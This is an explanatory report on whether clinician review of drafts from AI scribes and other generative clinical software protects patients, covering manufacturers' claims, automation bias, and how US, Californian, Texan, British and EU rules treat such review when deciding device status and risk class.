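# Clinician review as a risk control for generative clinical software

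## What do manufacturers claim when they say a clinician checks every output?

Generative clinical software uses a generative model, usually a large language model, to write clinical text such as consultation notes, discharge summaries, letters, replies to patients, reports and suggested diagnoses. Manufacturers commonly state that a health professional will read each draft, correct it and approve it before anyone acts on it. This is clinician review, which policy documents often call keeping a "human in the loop". Manufacturers use it to argue that a product is not a medical device, to argue that a device belongs in a low risk class, and to record in a safety file that a hazard is under control.

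Few people dispute that clinicians should read what they sign, but they disagree about how much this protects patients. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) notes that American, European and World Health Organization bodies all recommend review, but argues that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

### What the software drafts

Ambient scribes, which British regulators call ambient voice technology, record a consultation and draft the note. *AI Scribes for Clinical Practice*, an article on the medical education site LITFL, says scribes have become near-routine in many clinical settings faster than clinicians have learned to use them safely. The Australian company Heidi reports 70,000 clinicians, 15 NHS trusts and more than 1,200 general practices in a single British procurement, in the banner above *Scribe* (2026), the usage policy for its product. Scribes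 also do more than they used to. Microsoft advertises that Dragon Copilot produces referral letters and after-visit summaries for patients, and captures more than twelve types of clinical order from the conversation.

Reviewing a discharge summary is a different task because the software may draw on the electronic record as well as transcripts, and the doctor who signs may have seen only part of the patient's stay. To check the draft properly, the doctor then has to go back through the record, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save.

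Generated replies to patient messages appear as drafts in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician either edits and sends them or writes a reply from scratch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or de-identified messages. The live pilots ran mainly in the inbox of Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, where clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

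Report drafting turns a specialist's findings into a formatted report. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of American policy, gives the example of software that uses a radiologist's findings, without analysing the image itself, to propose a summary and a specific diagnostic recommendation. If a healthcare provider is in the loop, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may apply enforcement discretion to such a tool, meaning that it chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply.

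Some products also suggest diagnoses or treatments. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), includes a worked example of a scribe with an optional "generated insights" feature that adds possible diagnoses and follow-up to the summary. A clinician can check a note against what people said in the room, but a transcript can't show whether a suggested diagnosis is right. The clinician has to judge that through clinical reasoning, after seeing the software's answer.

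### From recording to signed note

An invented consultation shows the difficulties a reviewer faces. A 71-year-old woman comes with her husband to see her general practitioner (GP) about aching shoulders and hips that are stiff every morning. The GP suspects polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition that usually responds to steroids, and tells her to start prednisolone at fifteen milligrams a day. The patient mentions that she had a bleeding stomach ulcer some years ago. The clinic is running late, and the GP forgets to ask about headaches or changes in vision, which can be signs of a related disease of the arteries that can cause blindness.

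A phone on the desk records the consultation. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note. The draft note is on the screen before the next patient has sat down, and it contains three errors.

The note gives the dose as 50 mg because the speech recogniser mistook "fifteen" for "fifty". The ulcer is missing because the language model left it out when condensing the conversation. This is an omission, meaning that the generated text leaves out relevant information from the source. The note also contains the line "No headache or visual disturbance", which is a hallucination, meaning generated content that the source does not support. Nobody asked about these symptoms, but notes about this condition usually include such a line.

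The husband's presence adds another chance for error. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* on Dragon Copilot says the software identifies the clinician as the primary speaker and groups everyone else together. If the husband had said he takes a blood thinner, the drug could have ended up in his wife's note.

The GP can compare the draft with up to four things: the transcript, the audio, the patient's existing record and her own memory. The transcript would reveal the invented sentence about headaches, but only if she searched it and found that nobody had asked about them. The ulcer missing from the draft is in the transcript and may be in the existing record, but nothing in the draft shows that it was left out, so she would need some other reason to look. The transcript has the same wrong dose as the draft, "fifty", so even a careful comparison of the two would not reveal the error. Only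 the audio or her memory would, unless she writes the prescription herself and notices the mismatch then.

In practice, the sources a reviewer can consult depend on the product and on local settings. Microsoft's *Review and transfer your note* says that a user can view the note and transcript side by side on a computer, but not in the mobile app. Bishops Road Medical Centre, a Welsh practice that uses Heidi, promises patients in its notice *Use of Ambient Scribe Technology* that it stores no audio recordings. Patients have good reason to want that promise, but it means that a GP there who doubts a dose an hour later has no recording to replay.

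### How the companies put it

Manufacturers' documents assign the checking to clinicians in several ways. Microsoft requires the clinician to review and validate all generated content before it enters the medical record. Its *Intended use cases* also states, "In all cases, a licensed medical staff member reviews and signs the output." Read literally, that is a testable factual claim about what happens in clinics rather than an instruction.

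Heidi makes users responsible for verifying the accuracy of notes, summaries and translations before relying on them, "even where Heidi offers functionality designed to assist users to verify outputs". PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA Ambient Scribe Services* (2026), a contract for a scribe built on technology from the French company Nabla, similarly makes customers responsible for "independently reviewing, verifying, and assessing" what the software produces.

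Abridge, an American scribe company, is less explicit. Its terms of use for clinicians, last updated in November 2025, disclaim any warranty of accuracy and leave diagnosis and advice to the clinician's professional judgment and review of the data, but they do not spell out a duty to check each note. Elsewhere Abridge describes software that detects and corrects unsupported claims before the clinician sees the draft, so the clinician is not the only safeguard. On its product page, Abridge also promises a note "ready for review the moment the visit ends" and a shorter time to signature. Time to signature can fall because drafts are better or because clinicians read less of them, and a hospital cannot tell which from the figure alone.

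Health authorities give much the same instruction. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure users review and approve outputs before any further action. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025) calls for review of every output and warns in the same passage that clinicians are prone to accept a scribe's draft as accurate and complete.

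That warning describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Microsoft lists it among its concerns about Dragon Copilot, along with omitted findings and hallucinated details. Psychologists use a separate term, vigilance decrement, for the decline in detection when people watch for rare events over a long time. A GP with automation bias may trust the first draft she sees, while vigilance decrement would affect her later, after a long run of error-free drafts.

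### The case for relying on review

Defenders of the claim argue that signing a generated draft is an extension of ordinary practice. Senior doctors have always signed notes that trainees wrote and letters that secretaries typed, and for years they have signed text from dictation software. Heidi appeals to this practice when it advertises its scribe as "your very own junior resident". On this view, the draft is preparatory work that becomes the clinician's own statement when they sign it.

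Manufacturers also say that the clinician is the best person to check the output. She was in the room, knows the patient and can see at once when a sentence does not fit, whereas an outside auditor would need the whole record. She also has a professional duty to keep accurate notes, regardless of the software company's terms. In its answers in the American Psychiatric Association's *APA MentalHealthIT Heidi Inquiry* (2025), Heidi told psychiatrists that its product requires human oversight and that practitioners keep full control of the documentation because they can edit everything before approving it.

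The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, wrote to the FDA about generative AI in November 2025. It asked the agency not to demand full explainability, and to define evidence-based thresholds that show how "model performance, safeguards, and human oversight can collectively ensure patient safety". This position is more careful than claiming that a human checks everything, because it treats oversight as one of several measures whose combined effect must be supported by evidence. The letter includes no estimate of how much oversight contributes and no method for measuring it. GRIP's *Epic Systems, Oracle Health submit recommendations for HHS AI guidance* reports that a few months later, two of the largest suppliers of health records told the FDA's parent department that AI should support clinical work while clinicians keep the authority to decide.

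A doctor who dictates has composed every statement herself and reads the text to check that the machine took it down correctly, whereas a generated note can contain statements that nobody composed, such as the line about headaches. Reviewing a trainee's note is a closer comparison, since trainees also leave things out and get things wrong. But a supervisor can ask a trainee, "Did you actually check her vision?", and over some months learns whose notes need a second look. These precedents show that signing other people's drafts is a normal and accepted part of medicine, but they don't provide a detection rate (the share of erroneous drafts whose error the reviewer finds and corrects), and nobody can infer one for language models from them.

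### Three uses of the same claim

In Britain, a product is legally a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, but not if it only documents a conversation. The MHRA judges the intended purpose from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. Clinician review supports the argument that a product is not a device, because if the clinician makes every decision and corrects every line, the software only saves typing. *Ambient voice technology regulation*, a position statement from the British technology trade body techUK, describes most scribes on the market as "administrative tools", and Microsoft declares that Dragon Copilot is not a medical device. Regulators do not always accept this description. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* reports that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration had heard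 from users that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician never mentioned. In the United States, the FDA's criteria for device status include whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation.

A device's risk class is the legal category that determines how much outside scrutiny it gets before sale. Britain has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and manufacturers need a certificate from an independent body for Class IIa and above. Heidi has registered its scribe in Class I, while describing it as "solely" for administrative assistance and documentation. The argument for relying on clinician review is that software is less dangerous under supervision than when it acts alone. The FDA is considering this idea in a discussion paper that changes no policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics,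 describes a proposal to score risk partly by how independently the software acts, on a scale that places supervised action just before full autonomy.

A risk control is a measure that a manufacturer credits with lowering the probability or severity of harm. The manufacturer might list "wrong dose in note" as a hazard in its risk file, enter "clinician reviews and corrects the draft" as the control, and mark the remaining risk as acceptable. In doing so, it assumes that clinicians find wrong doses often enough to matter.

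A manufacturer can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. The MHRA's guidance places the scribe in the consultation above outside device law if its maker sells it purely as a documentation aid, but the same software becomes a device if the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The GP's chance of noticing the wrong dose is the same in both cases. Even proof that doctors catch nearly every error would not turn a product that the manufacturer intends for diagnosis into an administrative one. The MHRA treats software that suggests diagnoses "for a clinician's review" as a device.

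A low risk class also does not show that clinician review works. The class depends on legal rules about a product's purpose and function, so a company can reach Class I without measuring how well anyone reviews the output. An instruction to check is weak evidence in a risk file, because the MHRA ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction and expects manufacturers to try safer design and other protective measures first. A clause that makes users responsible for accuracy reduces risk even less than a warning, because it assigns responsibility for an error without making the error easier to see. Microsoft and Heidi both acknowledge that their products can make mistakes, but their documents give no figure for how often clinicians catch them.

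## Does clinician review keep software outside device law in the United States?

Clinician review alone does not keep software outside device law in the United States. Congress has excluded some software that advises clinicians, but only if the manufacturer intends clinicians to be able to examine the reasons for the advice, not just read the output. Scribe software mostly relies on other routes out of device law, which depend on what the software is for and very little on who checks it.

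The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* lists requirements that device status can place on manufacturers, including FDA review before sale, labelling rules, registration and a quality system for manufacturing.

### The four criteria for decision support

Congress excluded some software functions from the definition of a device in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The federal service govinfo publishes the official text, and a copy that CustomsMobile checked in June 2026 has the same wording. The section lists five kinds of excluded function. The fifth is clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and it is excluded only if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in a guidance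 document, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers use it to predict when the agency will act.

To meet Criterion 1, software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. It can use a single blood glucose result, but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. Generative software that works from text usually meets the criterion, even when the text describes an image, because the FDA counts a radiologist's written report as medical information.

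Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyse or print medical information. This can be about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, or general, such as clinical studies and guidelines. The FDA expects general information to be independently verified and supported by evidence while "not omitting material information".

Under Criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. A list of treatment options, even a ranked one, meets this criterion. Software does not meet it if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", or if the manufacturer intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgment. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device.

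That last rule matters for generated replies to patient messages. If a clinician edits and sends each draft, the manufacturer can argue that its software advises the clinician. If the software sends the same medical advice by itself, the patient receives the recommendation. The guidance does not discuss drafted replies, so this is an inference, but clinician review probably changes the legal analysis most here. The draft would still have to meet the other criteria.

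### Intention, not performance

Criterion 4 looks most like clinician review. It requires the manufacturer to intend the software to enable the professional "to independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

A doctor can read a draft closely and sign it without learning the basis for its output, such as why the software recommended one drug over another. The FDA therefore concentrates on what the manufacturer discloses. It recommends that the software or its labelling identify the inputs and the intended users and patients, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient with each recommendation and warn of missing or unexpected inputs.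 Manufacturers may take a different approach if it achieves the same purpose.

Criterion 4 does not depend on whether clinicians use the information. If a manufacturer designed and labelled a product so that doctors could review the explanations for its suggestions, the product could meet the criterion even if a hospital's doctors accepted those suggestions for a year without opening an explanation. A product that did not show which facts about the patient it had used would fail, even if its users looked up the trials behind every suggestion.

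A practical argument for a test based on intention is that a manufacturer needs to know whether device law applies before it sells anything. If legal status depended on how people behaved, the same software could be a device in a careless hospital but not in a careful one. However, a hospital cannot infer the detection rate from the software's non-device status.

The statute takes a little more account of real conditions through a reserve power held by the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA. The Secretary can bring excluded decision support back under device law after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. One factor to consider is whether professionals have "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of a recommendation.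 Use in a crowded clinic could therefore count against a product, although the factor concerns the opportunity for review, not how many errors reviewers find.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the September 2022 version, and lists it as final on its page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the 6 January update.

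The biggest change concerns software that gives one answer. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the two versions criterion by criterion in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. In 2022, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single, specific output "rather than a list of options". The new version omits that wording. The FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that such software still fails Criterion 3. For manufacturers, the practical result is the same as an exclusion, but the FDA can reverse this policy.

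The FDA also removed a statement that software giving a risk score for a specific disease fails Criterion 3, and it now lists several risk scores as examples of enforcement discretion. For Criterion 4, it asks for a summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user, and advises manufacturers not to overload clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because they thought the 2022 disclosure requirements were virtually impossible to meet.

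The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias. According to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note*, the 2022 guidance discussed it under Criterion 3 and connected it with software that presents a single output. The 2026 guidance discusses it under Criterion 4, where the remedy is to let the professional review the basis for the software's suggestion. In 2022 the FDA responded to the danger of a single suggestion by regulating the software, but it now relies more on the clinician's ability to question the suggestion.

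Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changes. Covington says it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation, note that the FDA did not seek public comment, and question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. "Incremental" seems fair for decision support in general, since the four criteria remain. The change is larger for a generative tool that drafts one diagnosis for a doctor to approve, because the new wording offers a way to avoid the regulation that the 2022 wording pointed towards.

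The condition that only one option is appropriate is hard to apply because the guidance gives no procedure for deciding when it holds. One example describes software that may offer a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". Generative software can also present a single diagnosis because it failed to generate a plausible alternative. The clinician would then have to think of that alternative with nothing on the screen to suggest it.

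### The radiology summary and its variants

The radiology software from the previous section works only from the radiologist's findings. According to the FDA's guidance, it bases its diagnostic recommendation on clinical guidelines, and a professional should review, revise and finalise the result. The FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion under these conditions.

Under the guidance, the same software is a device if it also analyses the image to produce the findings or take measurements, and the FDA will focus its oversight on it. The radiologist can still correct the draft and may be able to see the same image, but the software is a device regardless because it now fails Criterion 1.

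In the second variant, the software works only from the radiologist's findings but bases its diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". The FDA also intends to oversee this software as a device. This could be a serious problem for a product that uses a general language model to interpret the findings, because the model's answer may draw on textbooks, forum posts and outdated papers in proportions that nobody can establish. A product that takes its recommendation from a named guideline is in a better position.

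The other examples follow the same pattern.

| The FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion | The FDA intends to oversee the variant |
|---|---|
| A proposed treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment | The software also analyses PET scans |
| A recommendation of one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | The software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
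| A prediction of future cardiovascular events | The prediction covers the next 24 hours |
| One care pathway for a patient with chronic low back pain | The patient has acute back pain from an injury |

The phrase "reviewed, revised, and finalized" appears in the examples for radiology summaries, cognitive impairment and differential diagnosis. It describes how the manufacturer expects professionals to use the software, and a manufacturer that advertised its reports as ready to file without review could hardly rely on those examples. But the phrase doesn't decide how the software is regulated. In the radiology variants and in every row of the table, the professional could check the output just as diligently under either outcome, and the input or the urgency makes the difference.

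### Limits that the FDA sets itself

The firmest limit applies to critical, time-sensitive decisions. The FDA does not accept that software for these decisions can meet Criterion 4, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to independently review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. So is software that uses a radiologist's reported findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre, even though it does not analyse the image itself.

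The patient with aching shoulders from the previous section shows where the line between device and non-device software might fall. If the scribe's maker added a feature that listed blood tests for the GP to consider over the coming week, timing would not make it a device. A feature that warned of an immediate threat to the patient's sight and called for same-day treatment would support a time-critical decision, so it would be a device even if the GP reviewed its output.

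The guidance defines time by the urgency of the decision and includes little about the clinician's workload. In its examples of acceptable software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence. A GP who is running forty minutes late may have less time for a routine suggestion than a hospital specialist has for an urgent one, but only the urgent suggestion fails the guidance's test for time.

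The FDA also considers the level of automation but gives no scale or threshold for it. It is concerned about automation bias, which can lead professionals to follow incorrect advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt them. The only research it cites on this bias is a 2004 conference paper about time-critical decision support. The agency concludes from this that software outside device law must let professionals review the basis for its advice and reach their own judgment. This conclusion assumes that an explanation protects people against the bias, which only experiments can establish.

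The guidance says that "in some cases" developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their product meets Criterion 4, but it does not identify those cases or set a pass mark. This is the closest it comes to asking for evidence. It does not otherwise mention human factors testing, in which representative users try out a device under realistic conditions. A manufacturer that decides its software is not a device submits no application to the FDA, so the agency may never see a test or learn that the manufacturer did not run one.

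### Can a clinician review a language model's basis?

The guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a manufacturer might describe but never mentions language models.

One argument that clinician review does not keep software outside device law is that the FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the labelling states its purpose and intended users, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still calls it a device because clinicians are not told which information from the record it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

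A general language model can have all of these gaps. Its training data may be secret, and it computes its answer using billions of parameters, so there is no short list of variables for a doctor to inspect. The doctor can ask for an explanation, but the model generates that too, and it may sound convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. If Criterion 4 requires access to the actual reasons for an output, a language model that answers from its training probably fails it.

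On the other view, the basis of a recommendation is the medical evidence for it, not the computation behind it. The FDA applies its guidance regardless of how complex or proprietary the software is, which would make little sense if clinicians had to follow every calculation. In its example for end-stage kidney disease, acceptable software names the practice guidelines, shows how the patient's information matches their criteria and indicates what is missing from the record. A product containing a language model could do the same by retrieving a guideline, displaying the relevant passage and linking each fact about the patient to an entry in the record, so that the doctor could reach the conclusion herself.

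The second view is convincing for products of that kind if the evidence they display supports the recommendation. A list of references is not enough. The FDA classifies a tool that ranks depression treatments as a device because the tool does not give users the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The argument is much weaker when a model produces an open-ended diagnosis from its general training, because the doctor can judge whether the diagnosis is plausible but can't see the basis for it.

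Omissions remain a problem even for a product with good references. Suppose the software recommends prednisolone for the patient with aching shoulders and cites the correct guideline, but has dropped her history of a bleeding ulcer. The GP can check everything on the screen, and all of it is true. The FDA wants software to report missing inputs, but the software cannot warn the GP about an omission it hasn't detected.

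### How scribes and record systems stay outside

A scribe that only documents a consultation does not need the decision support exclusion. As in Britain, device law depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose and does not cover software without a medical purpose. Innolitics' *2019 FDA Guidance*, a transcript of the agency's general policy on software, makes the same point about many software functions. If a manufacturer sells its scribe as a typing aid and the software does nothing more, this is the simplest argument that it falls outside device law, and it applies whether or not the clinician reads the note.

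Section 520(o) also excludes software for administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a device. The listed examples mostly concern running an organisation, such as billing, appointment schedules, stock and insurance eligibility, and do not include writing clinical notes. The word "including" leaves room for other functions, but a clinical note is quite different from an appointment schedule because later clinicians will use it to treat the patient.

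The exclusion for electronic patient records, in section 520(o)(1)(C), looks more promising because it mentions review. It covers software for transferring, storing, converting or displaying the equivalent of a paper chart, on three conditions. First, health care professionals, or people working under their supervision, must have "created, stored, transferred, or reviewed" the records. Second, the records must be part of certified health information technology. Third, the manufacturer must not intend the software to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment.

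Review is therefore one of four ways to meet the first condition. A record also meets it if a nurse stored or transferred the record, even if no one read it for errors. A manufacturer could plausibly argue that a generated note meets the condition once a doctor has approved it. The manufacturer would still have to meet the other two conditions and show that composing a new note from a conversation counts as converting or displaying a chart. That would be hard to show, because the language model determines what the note includes and leaves out.

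Discharge software can fall under the decision support criteria instead. The FDA says patient summaries can meet Criterion 3, and one of its examples is software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a professional prepare discharge papers. This software must also meet Criterion 4, so the professional must be able to see where the suggested instructions came from.

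A scribe's regulatory status changes when it interprets the audio it records. The FDA treats software as a device if it analyses the sound of a patient coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. Converting a patient's words into text for a note has no diagnostic purpose, even if the microphone and recording are the same.

Many products do both kinds of work, and American law assesses each function separately. If a scribe writes notes and also suggests diagnoses, the note-writing can stay outside device law, but the diagnostic feature is a device unless it meets the four criteria. When the FDA assesses a device function, it may consider how the product's other functions affect it. Errors in a generated note would affect a diagnostic feature that reads it, so the FDA could consider the quality of the notes even though it could not regulate the note-writing as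 a device.

### State laws that refer to review

States regulate how clinicians and health facilities use software, whether or not the law treats it as a device. California's AB 3030, whose codified text appears in LegalFina's *Section § 1339.75*, covers health facilities, clinics and doctor's offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

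Legislators added that exemption by amendment, as the Medical Board of California (2024) recorded while the bill was pending. The law does not define "read and reviewed", set a minimum standard or require a record of the review. A doctor who corrects a draft line by line and one who glances at it before pressing send can both claim the exemption. The patient gets no notice in either case, and so has one less reason to question a message that seems wrong. The Medical Board has jurisdiction over doctors who break the rule, but it would need a way to show that a doctor had not read what she sent.

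The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, only if they review all records created with AI. The review must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes* (2025) shows the same wording in the codified law. Practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI, even if they review the records, whereas in California review removes the need for disclosure.

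Earlier versions of the Texas bill required more of practitioners. As introduced, the bill covered AI for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to ensure that information was accurate before entering it in the record. A later House version required them to check that the data was "accurate and properly managed". An amendment then replaced the explicit duty of accuracy with the reference to the Medical Board's standards. The final law is also narrower because it ties the duty to diagnostic use, so a practitioner who uses an AI scribe only for documentation can argue that it does not apply.

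Under the Texas law, the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and up to $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. Regulators can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations. The financial penalties give practitioners a reason to review records, but the law does not require anyone to measure how many errors they find.

California went further in September 2026 with AB 1979, though not as far as its legislators first proposed. The law requires health facilities and practices to take reasonable steps so that a provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI decision support informs care. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), excludes documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment. It also prohibits AI from independently performing clinical functions that legally require a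 licence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

An earlier draft of the bill required licensed professionals to exercise independent judgment when they reviewed and approved clinical decisions based on AI. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), amendments changed this to require only that they retain the ability to do so, and deleted a requirement that facilities ensure no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The bill's author had warned that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", citing a study in which a biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. The final wording resembles the federal Criterion 4 because a facility can comply by making independent judgment possible, even if its clinicians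 don't exercise it.

A companion bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards that were outside the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

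## Does clinician review change a product's legal status or risk class in Britain and the European Union?

Clinician review does not determine a product's legal status or risk class. In Britain, a product's status depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. In the European Union, a software device's risk class depends mainly on the decisions its information supports and the harm those decisions could cause. Review helps a manufacturer argue that its software only does paperwork, but that argument fails once the software suggests a diagnosis.

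Great Britain still classifies devices under an annex to an EU directive that the EU has since replaced, while Northern Ireland follows the newer EU regulation. A company that sells the same scribe in Leeds and Belfast therefore has to follow both sets of rules.

### Nine products and one test

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products*, which applies existing British law to scribes and related products. The guidance is not binding, but it uses nine hypothetical products to show how the regulator interprets the law.

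| What the product does | Does a clinician review the output? | Is it a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | Yes | No |
| Summarises a consultation | Yes | No |
| Sorts details from a consultation into problem lists or medication lists | Yes | No |
| Matches clinical codes to terms the speakers used | Yes | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter from the record and transcripts | Yes | No |
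| Summarises a consultation and offers optional "generated insights" | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises a consultation, but the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| Files its own transcripts, then chooses and orders tests | No | Yes |
| Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses | Yes | Yes |

Clinicians review the output of all five products that are not medical devices and of three of the four that are, so review cannot explain the difference in legal status.

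A GP could check drafts from the summarising scribe and the scribe with "generated insights" with equal care, and correct either. The MHRA nevertheless treats the second product as a device, because its maker designed and promoted a feature that proposes diagnoses and treatments. The product is a device even though the maker tells users that it is not intended to provide clinical suggestions, and warns on screen that the insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. Disclaimers do not change a product's status if the product or its sales material implies a medical purpose.

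The discharge tool and the report tool are harder to tell apart because both take information from the patient's record and produce a formatted document for a clinician to check. The discharge tool presents existing medical information. The report tool also analyses the clinician's dictation and the patient's test results to recommend a diagnosis, and it may show little or none of its reasoning. The MHRA concludes that the report tool's maker intends the clinician to rely on the software's output rather than on her own knowledge.

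That reasoning resembles the FDA's Criterion 4, which concerns whether a professional can examine the basis for a recommendation. The MHRA accepts that decision support may fall outside device law if it only provides reference information and the professional relies on her own knowledge to decide. Displaying the reasons for a suggested diagnosis does not take a product outside device law in the same way. The product with "generated insights" is a device because of that feature alone, whether or not users can see why it made a suggestion.

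The only product without review also chooses and orders tests, so the example does not show what would happen if a plain scribe filed its notes unread. Such a scribe would still have no medical purpose under the legal definition, so removing the clinician could make it more dangerous without making it a device. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on this reading, though. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter also signed by the MHRA's chief executive, describes the excluded products as ones that transcribe, summarise, draft or suggest codes "for review by a clinician". The letter also tells hospital boards that users remain responsible for checking the software's output before relying on it for a patient's care.

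### Where paperwork ends

Some ordinary features can either record or advise. The MHRA's coding example covers only terms that someone explicitly mentioned. If the GP described earlier says "polymyalgia rheumatica" aloud, the software can offer the matching code and remain outside device law. If she only describes stiff shoulders and prescribes a steroid, and the software infers the condition, the MHRA's example does not cover it.

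Reminders are harder to classify. The MHRA allows a non-device product to point out potentially missing data, provided the maker does not intend it to derive or recommend new information that would affect the clinician's decisions. A reminder that the allergy field is empty seems to meet this condition, but a reminder that nobody asked about the patient's vision probably does not, because the software would have to connect the patient's symptoms with a disease that threatens sight.

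NHS England is even more cautious, and wants suppliers to reduce the risk that users will instruct a scribe to suggest diagnoses or "identify missing consultation components", especially if the product is not a registered device. A prompt about vision might have helped this GP more than an instruction to read her note carefully. But a manufacturer that added one would risk having its scribe classed as a medical device, so the present test gives companies a reason to leave the feature out.

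Changes made after a product goes on sale can also affect whether it counts as a medical device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider this with every change, and NHS England expects hospitals to have a process for noticing changes that might alter the product's status. Otherwise, an update could turn a documentation tool into a diagnostic one without the hospital knowing.

### The position in 2025

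A year earlier, the NHS had treated most of these products as devices. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that NHS England considered simple transcription tools unlikely to be devices, but thought that products using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device" and would need registration with the MHRA. Sinclair McAusland of the law firm Burges Salmon, in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, read this as consistent with the MHRA's view at the time that a scribe is a device if it produces summaries that people use for a medical purpose. Under that view, a scribe's status depends on how people use the summary, whereas under the 2026 guidance it depends on the manufacturer's purpose in producing the summary.

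In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to NHS organisations telling them to stop using unregistered AI scribes, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* (2025). Suppliers also had to hold Class I registration to join the NHS's national registry of scribes.

*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of 121 AI scribes, found only nine whose companies explicitly claimed Class I status, and the researchers could confirm that six of those were on the MHRA's register. Some other companies may have registered their products without advertising it, but a doctor choosing a scribe would have struggled to find out.

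NHS England has since revised its guidance to match the MHRA's, and now expects registration only "as applicable". The law did not change in between. techUK, which welcomed the new guidance, describes it as setting out how existing device law applies. The same scribe, with a doctor still reading its drafts, went from probably being a device to not being one because the regulator explained the test differently. The change did not depend on any new evidence about how well clinicians check summaries.

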